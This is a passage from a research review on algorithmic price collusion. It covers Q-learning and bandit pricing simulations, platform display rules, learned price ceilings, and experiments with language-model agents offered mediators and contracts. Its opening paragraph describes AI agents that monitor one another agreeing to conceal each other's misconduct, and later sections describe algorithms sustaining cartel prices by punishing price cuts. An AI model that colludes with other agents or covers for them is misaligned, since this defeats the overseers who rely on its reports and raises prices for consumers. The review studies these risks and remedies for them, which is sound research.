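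Agents that supervise one another may also agree to hide each other's misconduct. Idowu and colleagues propose paying agents to flag suspicious behaviour by their peers. Laffont describes research with Mathieu Meleu on two agents that can each report on the other. If only one has something to hide, it must pay the other to stay silent. If both do, they can agree to protect each other, which Laffont says takes a single telephone call. The designer may then do better to ignore one agent's reports, so that it cannot trade its silence for the other's. AI agents that message each other constantly could make such an exchange even more easily, which is a reason to give the monitoring to an agent that does not trade in the market.

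## Simulations: pricing algorithms with less information and more randomness

The theory so far assumes that sellers can work out their best strategies. Many pricing algorithms instead start with no knowledge of their market and learn by trial and error. Researchers simulate such algorithms to find out whether they would form a cartel on their own, and whether hidden prices or added randomness would stop them.

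### The standard experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up the experiment that many later simulations follow. Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same time, round after round. Each uses Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action. The algorithm chooses among 15 prices, from a little below the competitive price to a little above the monopoly price, and remembers what both sellers charged in the previous round. It therefore needs 15 estimates for each of 225 possible situations, or 3,375 in all. After each round it corrects one of them:

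new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight new experience gets, and δ is the discount factor. At first the algorithm explores by picking prices at random. Over time it explores less and picks the price with the highest estimate more often. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With mid-range settings, this took about 850,000 rounds.

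By then the sellers earned far more than they would have under competition. Their collusion index, computed from profits, averaged between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they could not exchange messages. When one seller cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew but remained substantial with three or four.

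In a simulated market, randomness can affect what sellers observe, when they change their prices, or how they choose those prices. Each kind interferes with a different part of the learning, so we can infer little about one from evidence about another.

### Randomness in what sellers observe

Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring*, simulated firms using Q-learning in Green and Porter's market, where each firm chooses its output and sees only the price. Demand is weak or strong with equal probability. Two competing firms would produce 100 units each, and two colluding firms 75 each.

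If both firms produce 75, the price is 140 when demand is weak and 160 when it is strong. If one firm secretly raises its output to 95, the price is 120 or 140. So a price of 140 can mean either weak demand or cheating, but a price of 120 can only mean cheating.

The algorithms still learned to collude, though not fully, and their profits fell as monitoring got worse. A low price set off a price war whether cheating or weak demand had caused it. The wars were harshest at first and faded over several rounds, although the algorithms remembered only the last price and could not track how long a war had lasted.

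This experiment is a fairly weak test of secrecy. In its main version, only about a third of the possible prices leave a firm unsure what its rival produced, and when a firm raises its output from 75 to 95, its rival can tell from the price half the time. The experiment shows that hiding individual choices isn't enough when the market price still reveals so much about them.

### Randomness in when sellers change prices

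In the standard experiment, both sellers change their prices at the same moment. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, instead had each seller update at its own random times. Whenever one seller updates its price, the other updates at the same moment with probability q, which ranges from 0, where they almost never update together, to 1, where they always do.

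In practice, q could depend on how quickly a seller's software detects a rival's price change, or on how often one event, such as a surge in demand, prompts both sellers to act. A platform that processes its sellers' price changes could also set q.

Conjeaud and colleagues tested three versions of the algorithm, which differ in what it can base its price on:

| Information used | Sellers always update together | Sellers update independently |
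|---|---|---|
| Own past profits only | High prices, if exploration is rare | Profits close to competitive |
| Rival's average price since own last update | High prices, with punishment of price cuts | Hardly any punishment, and profits little better than from random pricing |
| Rival's current price | High prices, with punishment of price cuts | High prices and punishment persist |

A seller in the top row cannot punish its rival, because it does not know what the rival charges. Its high prices come from a cycle that depends on timing. In the two-seller market, suppose both algorithms charge the high price (H) and earn 4. One tries the low price (L), earns 5 and switches to it, and the other soon switches too. Both now earn 2, so their estimates for L fall. Their estimates for H do not change, because an algorithm updates only the estimate for the price it just charged. When the estimates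 for L fall below those for H, both return to H, earn 4 again and start a new cycle.

That last step works only if both sellers return to H together. If one goes back while the other is still at L, it earns nothing, its estimate for H drops, and it returns to L. Conjeaud and colleagues checked this explanation by letting two sellers make 100,000 updates together and then switching to independent updates. The periods of high prices died out, and the sellers ended up charging the low price most of the time.

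To look for punishment in the other two versions, they forced one seller to cut its price and recorded how both sellers behaved over their next 30 updates. They compared these reactions with those of barely trained algorithms. When sellers saw average prices and updated independently, the two groups' reactions were hard to tell apart. When sellers saw current prices, the trained algorithms consistently punished the cut, however the updates were timed. A seller that sees the current price can respond to a cut at its next update, so it does not need to update at the same time as its rival.

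Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms publish statistics averaged over time instead of competitors' current prices. They think their results count against rules that make prices visible and have sellers set them simultaneously, such as the one for petrol stations in Western Australia. They acknowledge that shoppers benefit from seeing current prices, so they would restrict how sellers collect them, for example by regulating software that copies prices from rivals' websites.

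Using average prices removed the punishments but did not make prices competitive. Conjeaud and colleagues report that the collusion index was barely above that of sellers that price at random. Their demand formula implies that random pricing scores roughly 0.4, because most of the available prices are above the competitive one. So the proposal would leave sellers with a substantial part of the extra profit, at least while their algorithms are this simple. The evidence is also thin, with only ten training runs for each value of q.

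### Randomness in how sellers choose prices

*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies an even simpler kind of algorithm, the bandit. It tracks the average profit from each of its own actions and has no information about rivals, not even that they exist. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two sellers choose between a high price and a low one.

A deterministic bandit always makes the same choice after the same history. The best-known are upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which add a bonus to the average reward of any action they have seldom tried and pick the action with the highest total. Douglas and colleagues prove that two sellers using the same deterministic algorithm always end up preferring the high price, as long as the algorithm tries each price at least once.

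The proof relies on the two algorithms always choosing the same price. They start in the same state, so their first choices match, they earn the same amount, and their next choices match too. In the two-seller market, the only outcomes would be HH and LL. The high price therefore appears to earn 4 and the low price 2, and neither seller discovers that it could earn 5 by undercutting the other.

An algorithm that keeps choosing at random in a fixed share of rounds gets different evidence, because its own price no longer predicts its rival's. If the rival charges the high price with probability p, H earns 4p on average and L earns 2 + 3p, which is always more. Douglas and colleagues prove that two algorithms of this kind always learn to compete in the long run, provided their probabilities of choosing each price converge.

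Which price looks better to a seller depends on how often the sellers' choices coincide, which Douglas and colleagues call *synchronicity*. If the rival matches the seller's price in a share x of rounds, whichever price the seller picks, H earns 4x on average and L earns 5 − 3x. The high price looks better when x is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Randomness therefore helps only if the sellers' random choices are independent. In one of the paper's examples, each algorithm charges the high price with 99% probability in even rounds and 51% in odd rounds. Both algorithms randomize in every round, but their probabilities change together, so their prices tend to rise and fall together, and for some payoffs the high price still looks better. A regulator that required randomness would also have to ensure that sellers did not draw it from a common source.

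Random prices cost firms profit even after they have found the best price, so they have a reason to avoid randomizing permanently. Algorithms that explore at first and later stop may or may not settle on the high price. If each seller tries one price at random and then commits to whichever has the higher average, both settle on the high price a quarter of the time. This happens when both try the high price first, because the untested price still has an estimate of zero. The probability falls exponentially as the trial period gets longer. For the two sellers, an approximation in the paper implies a drop of about 9% per extra round.

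But more exploration doesn't always reduce collusion. If exploration fades gradually, sellers may compete early and lower their own estimates of what the low price earns, which later makes the high price look better. Douglas and colleagues give a rule of thumb for when exploration fades slowly. With the payoff from being the only seller to charge the high price set to zero, collusion is likely if mutual low prices earn less than a quarter of what mutual high prices earn. In the two-seller market, mutual low prices earn half as much as mutual high prices, so the rule predicts competition.

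### Sellers with different algorithms

Deterministic sellers no longer always collude once their settings or starting times differ. Douglas and colleagues ran 73,000 games between UCB sellers that gave different weights to exploration, and 41.3% ended in collusion. In another 71,000 games, both sellers used the same settings but one started up to 99 rounds before the other, and 37.7% ended in collusion. A longer head start made little difference. A slight change in the settings or payoffs could switch a pair from competition to collusion.

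Making sellers use different software would therefore reduce this kind of collusion without ending it. A little randomness may not prevent it, because UCB sellers with the same settings can still end up at the high price when they break ties at random, if their exploration setting is suitable. A vendor that supplies the same software to competing sellers could also cause high prices without designing the software to collude, because its customers' algorithms learn in the same way at the same time.

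### How much exploration owners would choose

In most of these simulations, the researcher sets the exploration rate. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) instead lets two owners choose a permanent rate for their memoryless Q-learning algorithms and counts only long-run profits. Conjeaud proves that both owners earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium.

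If only one seller explores, the other eventually settles permanently on the competitive price. The exploring seller learns to charge that price too, but it still occasionally tries higher prices and loses customers. It therefore earns less than the competitive profit, and its rival earns more. An owner facing an exploring rival can always beat the competitive profit by turning exploration off, so no equilibrium can leave an owner with less than the competitive profit. If neither seller explores, some pairs start at high prices and stay there, so their average profit is also above the competitive level.

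The theorem does not specify how far above it. In Conjeaud's simulations, each owner gained by exploring somewhat more than its rival, because its algorithm then spent more time undercutting a rival that was still charging the high price. Except in an equilibrium with no exploration, the owners explored more than would have maximised their joint profit, which weakened collusion but did not end it.

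Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) draw a more reassuring conclusion from a similar exercise in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*. In their model, each algorithm's owner chooses its learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and profits count from the first of 40,000 rounds. They simulated a million pairs of settings and found a single equilibrium, in which both algorithms explore 28% of the time and prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. They conclude that steady high prices require the algorithms' designers to coordinate their settings, and they would treat such coordination as explicit collusion.

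The two papers agree that owners acting separately would end up with profits above the competitive level. They disagree about how much to worry, partly because they differ on whether to count profit lost while an algorithm learns. The length of exploration doesn't matter if only long-run profit counts, but the long learning period in the standard experiment is hard to justify if those losses count too. Carissimo and colleagues find that gradually ending exploration, as the standard experiment does, is not the best choice for an owner in their game.

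### Collusion or poor learning

Calvano and colleagues use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. By that definition, bandits and memoryless Q-learners do not collude, because they cannot punish. They charge high prices because they have misjudged what a lower price would earn.

Buyers pay the same whether an algorithm keeps prices high by mistake or by punishing price cuts, but the remedy differs. Firms would have a reason to replace mistaken algorithms, because a seller with better software could profit by undercutting a rival that still used one. They would not have that reason if the rival would punish the price cut.

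Some researchers suspect that much of the published evidence of collusion reflects mistakes by the algorithms. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated algorithms that buy and sell electricity to operate batteries, and found that they quickly reached "seemingly collusive" decisions. According to Conjeaud and colleagues, Abada and Lambin attribute such outcomes to too little exploration. In later work with Tchakarov, they found that more advanced algorithms earned more than Q-learning without colluding. Epivent and Lambin found that Q-learning sellers "punish" price increases as well as cuts, and punishing increases is hard to explain as the defence of a cartel.

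Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) add two objections in their review, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to a different market. There is also little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

The standard experiment's results answer part of this criticism. With one typical choice of settings, half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium, and on average a seller could have gained only 0.2% by switching to its best reply. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later reply to critics, that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies.

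However, the same experiment contains signs of poor learning. The collusion index fell as sellers became less patient, as theory predicts, and reached 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. It then rose slightly as the discount factor fell further, although sellers that give future profits little weight should not be deterred by punishment. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower discount factor also disrupts learning. The sellers often played well along their usual path, but they very rarely had a best reply for every situation that might arise.

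There is therefore a good case that two Q-learning sellers really punish each other when they have trained against each other for a very long time and can see each other's prices. The case is weaker for sellers that meet unfamiliar rivals, and the definition excludes algorithms that do not observe their rivals at all.

### The cost to useful cooperation

None of these studies measures how much useful cooperation is lost when regulators hide prices or add randomness. They simulate markets in which sellers can cooperate only by raising prices, so less cooperation always counts as an improvement.

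Conjeaud comes closest, with a second game that does not involve prices. Two players each have two units of money, which they can put into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor between 1 and 2, and the players share it equally. Cooperation makes both better off and there are no outsiders to harm, yet the owners again choose more exploration than is best for them jointly. With more players, one player's exploration does less damage to the group's cooperation, so each has less reason to limit it, and average payoffs fall towards the level of mutual defection.

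In the two-seller market, choosing between L and joint delivery (J) is the same game as choosing between L and H, with the payoffs in different units. If a Q-learning algorithm explores at a given rate and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate, its choices depend only on the order of its estimates, and changing the units doesn't change that order. With the same random draws and correspondingly rescaled starting estimates, two algorithms would learn joint delivery exactly when they would have learned the cartel. Independent timing or permanent exploration would therefore prevent joint delivery to the same extent as the cartel.

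Random timing could leave joint delivery unaffected if a platform applied it only to price changes and let sellers arrange deliveries as they liked. It is still unknown how learning sellers would behave with all three actions available. A simulation could test this by adding joint delivery to the standard experiment and recording consumer surplus alongside profits.

### What simple learners cannot show

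Q-learning sellers are a poor guide to how more capable agents would behave. They start with no knowledge of markets, correct one estimate at a time and need hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle. An agent that already understands price wars could threaten one in the first round. If sellers can choose when to update their prices, it could also update at predictable times so that a rival could update at the same times, and their timing would no longer be independent.

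Capable agents could also recover information that a platform tries to blur. Demand in the experiments by Conjeaud and colleagues has no random element, so a seller that knew the demand formula could work out its rival's current price from its own sales. The Q-learning algorithm cannot make that calculation.

Published averages can reveal current prices too. If a rival's average price was \$10.00 over nine days and \$9.80 over ten, it must have charged \$8.00 on the tenth. A platform could avoid this by publishing averages only for non-overlapping periods, such as calendar months, and only after each period ends. Even then, a seller could collect current prices by posing as a shopper.

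## Simulations: platforms that set rules for learning sellers

An online marketplace can affect what its sellers earn without changing their prices or software, because it decides which sellers to show buyers. If it steers buyers to cheaper sellers, it makes undercutting more profitable and a cartel harder to sustain.

### Sending buyers to the cheaper seller

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, study two rules of this kind. The simpler rule shows buyers only the sellers with the lowest prices. Their 2020 working paper of the same title proves that in a competitive market this rule drives prices down to cost. Buyers have fewer products to choose from, but they still gain if the platform hides at most about 63% of them.

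The simple rule fails against a patient cartel. If all the sellers charge the same high price, the platform breaks the tie at random, so each gets its turn. When buyers see only one seller at a time, n sellers can sustain full collusion if their discount factor is above 1 − 1/n, which is 1/2 for two sellers. The cartel lowers its price a little, but not enough to compensate buyers for the lost choice.

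The second rule also rewards past price cuts. The cheapest seller becomes the only one buyers see, and it keeps that position in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin, called the advantage. This weakens the threat that holds a cartel together, because rivals can no longer punish a price cut just by matching it.

Suppose n sellers share a monopoly profit equally. Any of them could slightly undercut the rest, win the position and then keep it by charging no more than the advantage, because a rival would need a negative price to undercut it by that much. If the profit at that price is at least 1/n of the monopoly profit, every seller would rather leave the cartel. The cartel would have to give each seller more than 1/n of the total to keep them all, which is impossible however patient they are.

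In the two-seller market, a seller that undercut the cartel would keep earning 5 per round under the second rule, compared with 4 in the cartel, so undercutting would be more profitable at any discount factor. But the rule would also undermine joint delivery, because a seller that buyers cannot see has no parcels of its own to send.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest's *Supplement to “Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms”* (2023) extends the guarantee to rules that keep several sellers visible, but only when there are many sellers. If products differ as much as the more distinct ones in their simulations, the condition for showing two sellers at once is met only with more than 5,900 competitors.

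### How learning sellers responded

The 2020 working paper tests both rules on pairs of Q-learning sellers with a cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. The results depend on how much the products differ:

| | Similar products | More distinct products |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.10 | 1.47 |
| Price the algorithms reached without a rule | 1.74 | 1.68 |
| Cartel price | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Consumer surplus under the simple rule | +35% | −7% |
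| Consumer surplus under the second rule, at its best setting | +75% | +25% |

Buyers lose more when the platform hides a product if the products are more distinct. Johnson and colleagues reran this case with 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, applying each rule to 70% of buyers and showing the rest both products. The simple rule raised consumer surplus in 13% of the combinations, and the second rule raised it in 68%. With three sellers, the simple rule raised it in 0% and the second rule in 98%.

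In some cases, the second rule worked less well than the theory predicts. When every buyer saw only one seller, much of the gain disappeared. A hidden seller earns nothing over a wide range of prices, so its algorithm gets no sign that a lower price would help. Letting a few buyers see both products avoided this problem. Setting the advantage too high also reduced the gain, and at a discount factor of 0.99 the rule didn't help consumers at any setting tested.

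The rule worked better when sellers had more information. The original algorithms took only the last prices as input, not which seller held the advantage. When Johnson and colleagues added that information, the largest gain for consumers rose from 25% to 50%. They suggest that a platform explain its rule clearly so sellers can design their software around it.

### Letting the platform learn its rule

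*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) has the platform find a rule by reinforcement learning. It considers price ceilings, under which buyers see every seller that charges no more than the ceiling. In theory, a ceiling just above cost would be almost ideal, because all sellers would stay visible and charge close to cost.

In the two-seller market, a price ceiling between the low and the high price works like a ban on H. It blocks the cartel but still allows joint delivery, because both sellers stay visible at the low price. To set it, though, the platform has to know roughly what the goods cost.

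The platform learns by trying one rule after another on simulated sellers. In each trial, it commits to a rule, and two untrained Q-learning sellers adapt to it for 50,000 rounds, during which the platform receives no reward. The sellers then stop learning, and the platform receives the consumer surplus from the next 30 rounds as its reward. It adjusts the rule before the next trial.

Delaying the reward keeps the platform from judging a rule by prices that sellers charge only while they are still exploring. When Brero and colleagues instead rewarded the platform in every round, its rules did no better than the second rule of Johnson and colleagues. With the delayed reward, the platform's rules brought consumer surplus close to its maximum, with both sellers visible and charging the lowest available price above cost. The platform did about as well without access to the sellers' internal estimates,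 which a real marketplace would not have.

These rules were fitted to a seller cost of 1. When Brero and colleagues raised the cost to 1.38 or 1.67, the learned fixed ceiling left consumers with no surplus. A ceiling that depended on the sellers' current prices could work much better, provided training had included random prices in 40% of reward rounds.

### Costs the platform cannot see

*Stackelberg POMDP* (Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2026) makes unknown costs part of the training. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy and followers respond. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models repeated choices by someone who sees only part of the situation. The method turns the leader's problem into a POMDP by making the followers' learning part of the leader's environment.

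They prove that the best rule in this combined problem is also the best one the platform could commit to, given how those followers learn. The proof requires the rule to treat the same prices the same way throughout a trial. Otherwise the platform could teach the sellers under one rule and collect its reward under another. The platform's algorithm also has to credit decisions made while the sellers are adapting, because those decisions shape the prices the sellers settle on. Leaving those decisions out can push the rule in the wrong direction.

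The simulated market has two Q-learning sellers, each choosing among 15 prices from 1.00 to 2.10. Their common cost is either 1.00 or 1.50, with equal probability, and is hidden from the platform but known to the sellers. After seeing both prices, the platform applies a price ceiling that may depend on the prices it saw.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained the platform 25 times from different random starting points. They tested each final rule on 25 new pairs of sellers at each cost and compared the results with three other ways of choosing a rule. One was the best fixed cap, 1.55. Another was a hand-built rule that uses the lower of the two prices as the ceiling, but never sets it below 1.31 or above 1.55. The third was the best of 10,000 randomly chosen rules. Consumer surplus was as follows:

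| Rule | Cost 1.00 | Cost 1.50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Hand-built rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Best random rule | 0.514 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Learned rules, mean | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

The learned rules beat the fixed cap by 8.4% on average, but the hand-built rule beat the cap by 14%. The learned rules' average is low because five of the 25 training runs produced poor rules, which scored between 0.54 and 0.58. A platform could avoid those by testing its rules in simulation before using one. The rule that Gerstgrasser and colleagues chose in separate validation tests scored 0.755 with new sellers, 17% above the cap and about 3% above the hand-built rule.

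The fixed cap is also a weak benchmark when costs are low. It has to be high enough for sellers with a cost of 1.50, so it lets sellers with a cost of 1.00 charge more than the competitive price of 1.47.

The hand-built rule leads to lower prices when sellers' costs are lower, even though it doesn't use the cost as an input. When prices are between 1.31 and 1.55, the rule shows buyers only the cheaper seller, so low-cost sellers undercut each other until they reach 1.31. Below 1.31, it shows both sellers, and a further cut would lose more from the lower margin than it would gain from extra customers. Sellers with a cost of 1.50 stop at 1.55 because the next price down would mean a loss. The best learned rules led sellers to the same two prices.

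Consumers gain partly at the sellers' expense. The study's demand formula implies that two competing sellers with a cost of 1.50 would charge about 1.90 without a rule and earn 0.15 each per round. At a price of 1.55, they would each earn 0.02. The simulated sellers have no fixed costs and cannot leave the market, but real sellers might leave if their margins were this thin.

### Sellers that learn differently

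Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained and tested their rules on the same kind of Q-learning seller and left other algorithms to future work. Brero and colleagues varied when sellers restarted their learning, but those sellers still used Q-learning.

Some of the learned advantage might disappear with other sellers. With low costs, all 25 test pairs settled on a price of 1.31 under the selected rule, compared with 20 of 25 under the hand-built one. The two rules treat equal prices identically and differ only for some pairs of unequal prices, which changes what sellers experience while exploring. If sellers instead worked out the one-round equilibrium, they would charge 1.31 under the hand-built rule too, and that rule would also score 0.755.

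Sellers that plan ahead could be worse for consumers. Under the hand-built rule, two low-cost sellers that both charge 1.55 earn 0.254 each. If one cuts its price to 1.47, it becomes the only visible seller and earns 0.421. If the other responds by charging 1.31 from then on, each earns 0.152. The threat of this response can keep both sellers at 1.55 if their discount factor is at least (0.421 − 0.254)/(0.421 − 0.152), or 0.62. The simulated sellers have a discount factor of 0.95, so they are patient enough to hold the price at 1.55 if they can find that strategy.

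Consumers would then get 0.643 at either cost, the same as under the fixed cap. The cap therefore does not depend on how sellers learn, although the platform must know the highest cost it has to allow for. The rest of the rule depends on sellers failing to coordinate. It uses only current prices, so it cannot protect a seller that cut its price in an earlier round. The advantage in Johnson and colleagues' second rule does protect such a seller.

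Under all these rules, the platform judges sellers by price alone. Johnson and colleagues warn that real sellers might respond by offering cheap, low-quality goods, a possibility their simulations exclude.

### When the platform gains from high prices

In the learning experiments, the platform's reward is consumer surplus. The operator of a real marketplace also wants to make money, and its fees affect whether a rule that helps consumers is worth adopting.

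A platform that charges a fixed fee per item gains when lower prices increase sales, but one that takes a share of revenue can earn less even as sales rise. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations, the second rule lowered revenue per shopper when two sellers offered more distinct products. To break even, a platform taking a share of revenue would have to attract 2% more shoppers for every 1% rise in consumer surplus, compared with 0.27% more for a platform charging a fee per item.

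Whether the rules benefit the platform also depends on production costs. The supplement by Johnson and colleagues shows that when costs are close to zero, a platform that takes a share of revenue and cares only about its fees loses from both rules, because prices fall almost to zero. When costs are high enough, prices without a rule are above the level that maximises revenue, so lowering them can benefit the platform as well.

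*Algorithmic Collusion on Platforms* (2021) studies a platform that learns which products to promote to maximise its own profit. The platform prevents collusion when its fees depend on the quantity sold and facilitates it when they depend on sellers' profits. A platform that also sells its own goods can lead the other sellers to charge high prices.

Recommendation systems raise the same conflict. In *Algorithmic Collusion or Competition*, Xu, Lee and Tan (2023) simulate Q-learning sellers on a platform that chooses which products to recommend to each shopper, with shoppers' behaviour based on real data. Compared with random recommendations, maximising revenue raises prices, while maximising consumers' benefit lowers them to non-collusive levels. When the platform mixes the two goals, prices fall steadily as it gives more weight to consumers' benefit.

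A longer list of recommendations can hurt consumers even when the platform is trying to help them. Shoppers have more to choose from, but expensive products stay on the list and keep selling, so sellers have less reason to cut prices. Xu and colleagues find this effect when products differ a lot, but not when they are similar, because shoppers will pay more for the product they prefer when the others are very different.

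### Collusion that lowers prices

Sellers on many platforms also bid for advertising positions. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) simulates two Q-learning sellers that each choose a price and a bid for a sponsored place at the top of the search results. Some shoppers look only at the top because searching further takes time or effort.

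When search costs are high, competing sellers bid heavily for the top place and pass the expense on to buyers. Learning algorithms instead settle on low bids, which cuts the sellers' costs. The sellers would also gain from raising prices together, but the savings on advertising outweigh that incentive, so prices end up below the competitive level and sellers earn more.

This coordination resembles joint delivery more than a cartel, since the sellers save money together and buyers share the benefit. A rule that broke up all coordination between sellers would raise prices here, but a display rule based only on prices would not affect the low bids.

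The platform loses advertising revenue, but when search costs are high, its commissions on the extra sales more than make up for the loss. If the platform tries to recover the advertising revenue by raising the minimum bid, the algorithms coordinate even more strongly on low bids and that revenue falls further. Raising the commission instead increases the platform's profit, and in the simulations consumers and sellers remain better off than under competition.

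Zhao and Berman looked for the same pattern in Amazon data on about 2 million products and more than 2,000 search terms. Algorithm use was associated with lower prices where search costs were higher, as their model predicts. But they had to infer which markets used algorithms from whether sellers' prices moved together, which can also happen when costs or demand change for all sellers.

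## Experiments: agents that are offered a mediator or a contract

A mediator can hold two sellers to a joint delivery agreement or a cartel, but only if their agents delegate to it. Researchers have tested whether agents do so, first with agents that learn by trial and error and more recently with language models. Most of these agents delegate when they gain from it, so the outcome depends largely on which plan the mediator carries out. The experiments provide much less evidence about the choice of plan, because they leave out everyone the plan might harm.

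### A mediator that learns alongside the agents

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents it acts for. Each agent learned only from its own rewards and could either pick an action or delegate to the mediator. The mediator learned how to act for every group that might delegate, so as to maximize that group's total reward.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, two cooperators earned 2 each and two defectors earned nothing. If only one agent defected, it earned 7 and the cooperator lost 5. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With a mediator, both agents delegated to it in at least 96% of rounds. The mediator cooperated 98% of the time when both had delegated and almost always defected when only one had. Nobody had programmed it to make cooperation conditional; it defected for a lone delegator because that earns the delegator the most.

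This simple goal fails in larger groups. In a public goods game, each of three agents can put one unit into a pool, which doubles and is split equally among them. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. A mediator that contributes for them whenever two agents have delegated therefore gives the third a reason to stay out. Agents in the experiment delegated 66% of the time and obtained 65% of the possible gain. With 10 or 25 agents, they obtained almost none of it.

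Ivanov and colleagues added two constraints to the mediator's training. The first is that agents that delegate must do at least as well, on average, as they would by staying out. The second, the *encouragement constraint*, is that agents that stay out must do no better than they would by delegating. The training puts more weight on a constraint while the mediator violates it, and less once the mediator satisfies it comfortably.

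With three agents, the best such mediator contributes 75% of the time when two of them have delegated to it. The third agent then expects 0.75 × 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as from joining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time, and the agents obtained 89% of the possible gain. Groups of 10 and 25 agents obtained 83% and 82%.

The other constraint matters when the highest total payoff requires one agent to lose. In one game, the second agent can sacrifice its payoff so that the first earns 5. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, and mutual defection gives each 1. An unconstrained mediator usually chose the sacrifice, so the second agent almost never delegated. The constrained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40%. That gave the second agent about 1.2 on average, just enough to make delegating worthwhile, and both agents delegated at least 98%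 of the time.

Agents may also turn down a plan that brings a loss now and a larger gain later. Ivanov and colleagues tested a two-step game in which the first agent lost 1 by cooperating at the first step and gained 2 at the second. The agent delegated to the mediator at the first step 1% of the time when it decided separately at each step, and 99% of the time when one decision covered both. The paper calls the number of steps covered by one decision the *commitment window*. In a public goods game with three agents and ten rounds, lengthening the window from one round to ten raised the constrained mediator's score from 0.48 to 0.99 out of 1. A long window would help a cartel's mediator as much as a regulator's to keep sellers from leaving for a rival mediator.

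The encouragement constraint would be useful to a large cartel too. When several sellers charge a high price, one that stays out can undercut them and earn more than a member does. A mediator trained under this constraint would hold the price up less often until that seller joined. The constraint puts a negative weight on the rewards of agents that stay out. Ivanov and colleagues stress that this is not punishment, since the mediator's members only cooperate less among themselves, but it might seem the same to a small seller that would rather compete than join a cartel.

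The Pareto mediator attracts agents by never leaving a delegator worse off than it would have been under the actions the agents submitted. McAleer and colleagues tested it with two learning agents that collect apples, which stop growing unless an agent cleans a polluted river. The agents learned to delegate every time. They never learned to delegate to a mediator that punishes agents for staying out, because early in training, when one agent delegated, the other usually had not, and the punishment hurt both.

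In the restaurant-booking simulation by McAleer and colleagues, diners could refuse the mediator, which protected them from its mistakes. When the mediator knew little about what diners liked, many booked for themselves, and total welfare stayed well above what a planner with the same information achieved by assigning everyone a table.

### Language models that write their own mediators

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models would find the cooperative equilibria that their theorem guarantees. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All six date from 2025 or earlier. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who then decides whether to share the returns.

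Each model was told to maximise its own points, and the actions had neutral names such as A0 and A1. Every combination of models played each game three times under almost every mechanism, and the models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

Under mediation, each agent first proposed a rule that set the mediator's action for each possible number of agents that delegated to it. The agents then marked every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most approvals won, and a random draw broke ties. Each agent then saw the winning rule and chose whether to delegate. The agents proposed and voted on contracts in the same way, but the winning contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

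The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
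| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common, as they might if users switched to whichever agent served them best. Without a mechanism, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated often. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed models that cooperated badly. Because the simulation changes only how common each model is, not how it behaves, the scores near 1 mean that some of the six already cooperate almost perfectly with one another.

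Before selection, mediation scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

Some players also gained a lot at others' expense, which the averages don't show. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if nobody had contributed, while Qwen earned 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues describe the model as sometimes overly nice under contracts. An agent that signs a contract can therefore end up worse off than it would without one, even though the theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which everyone gains.

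### The quality of the proposals

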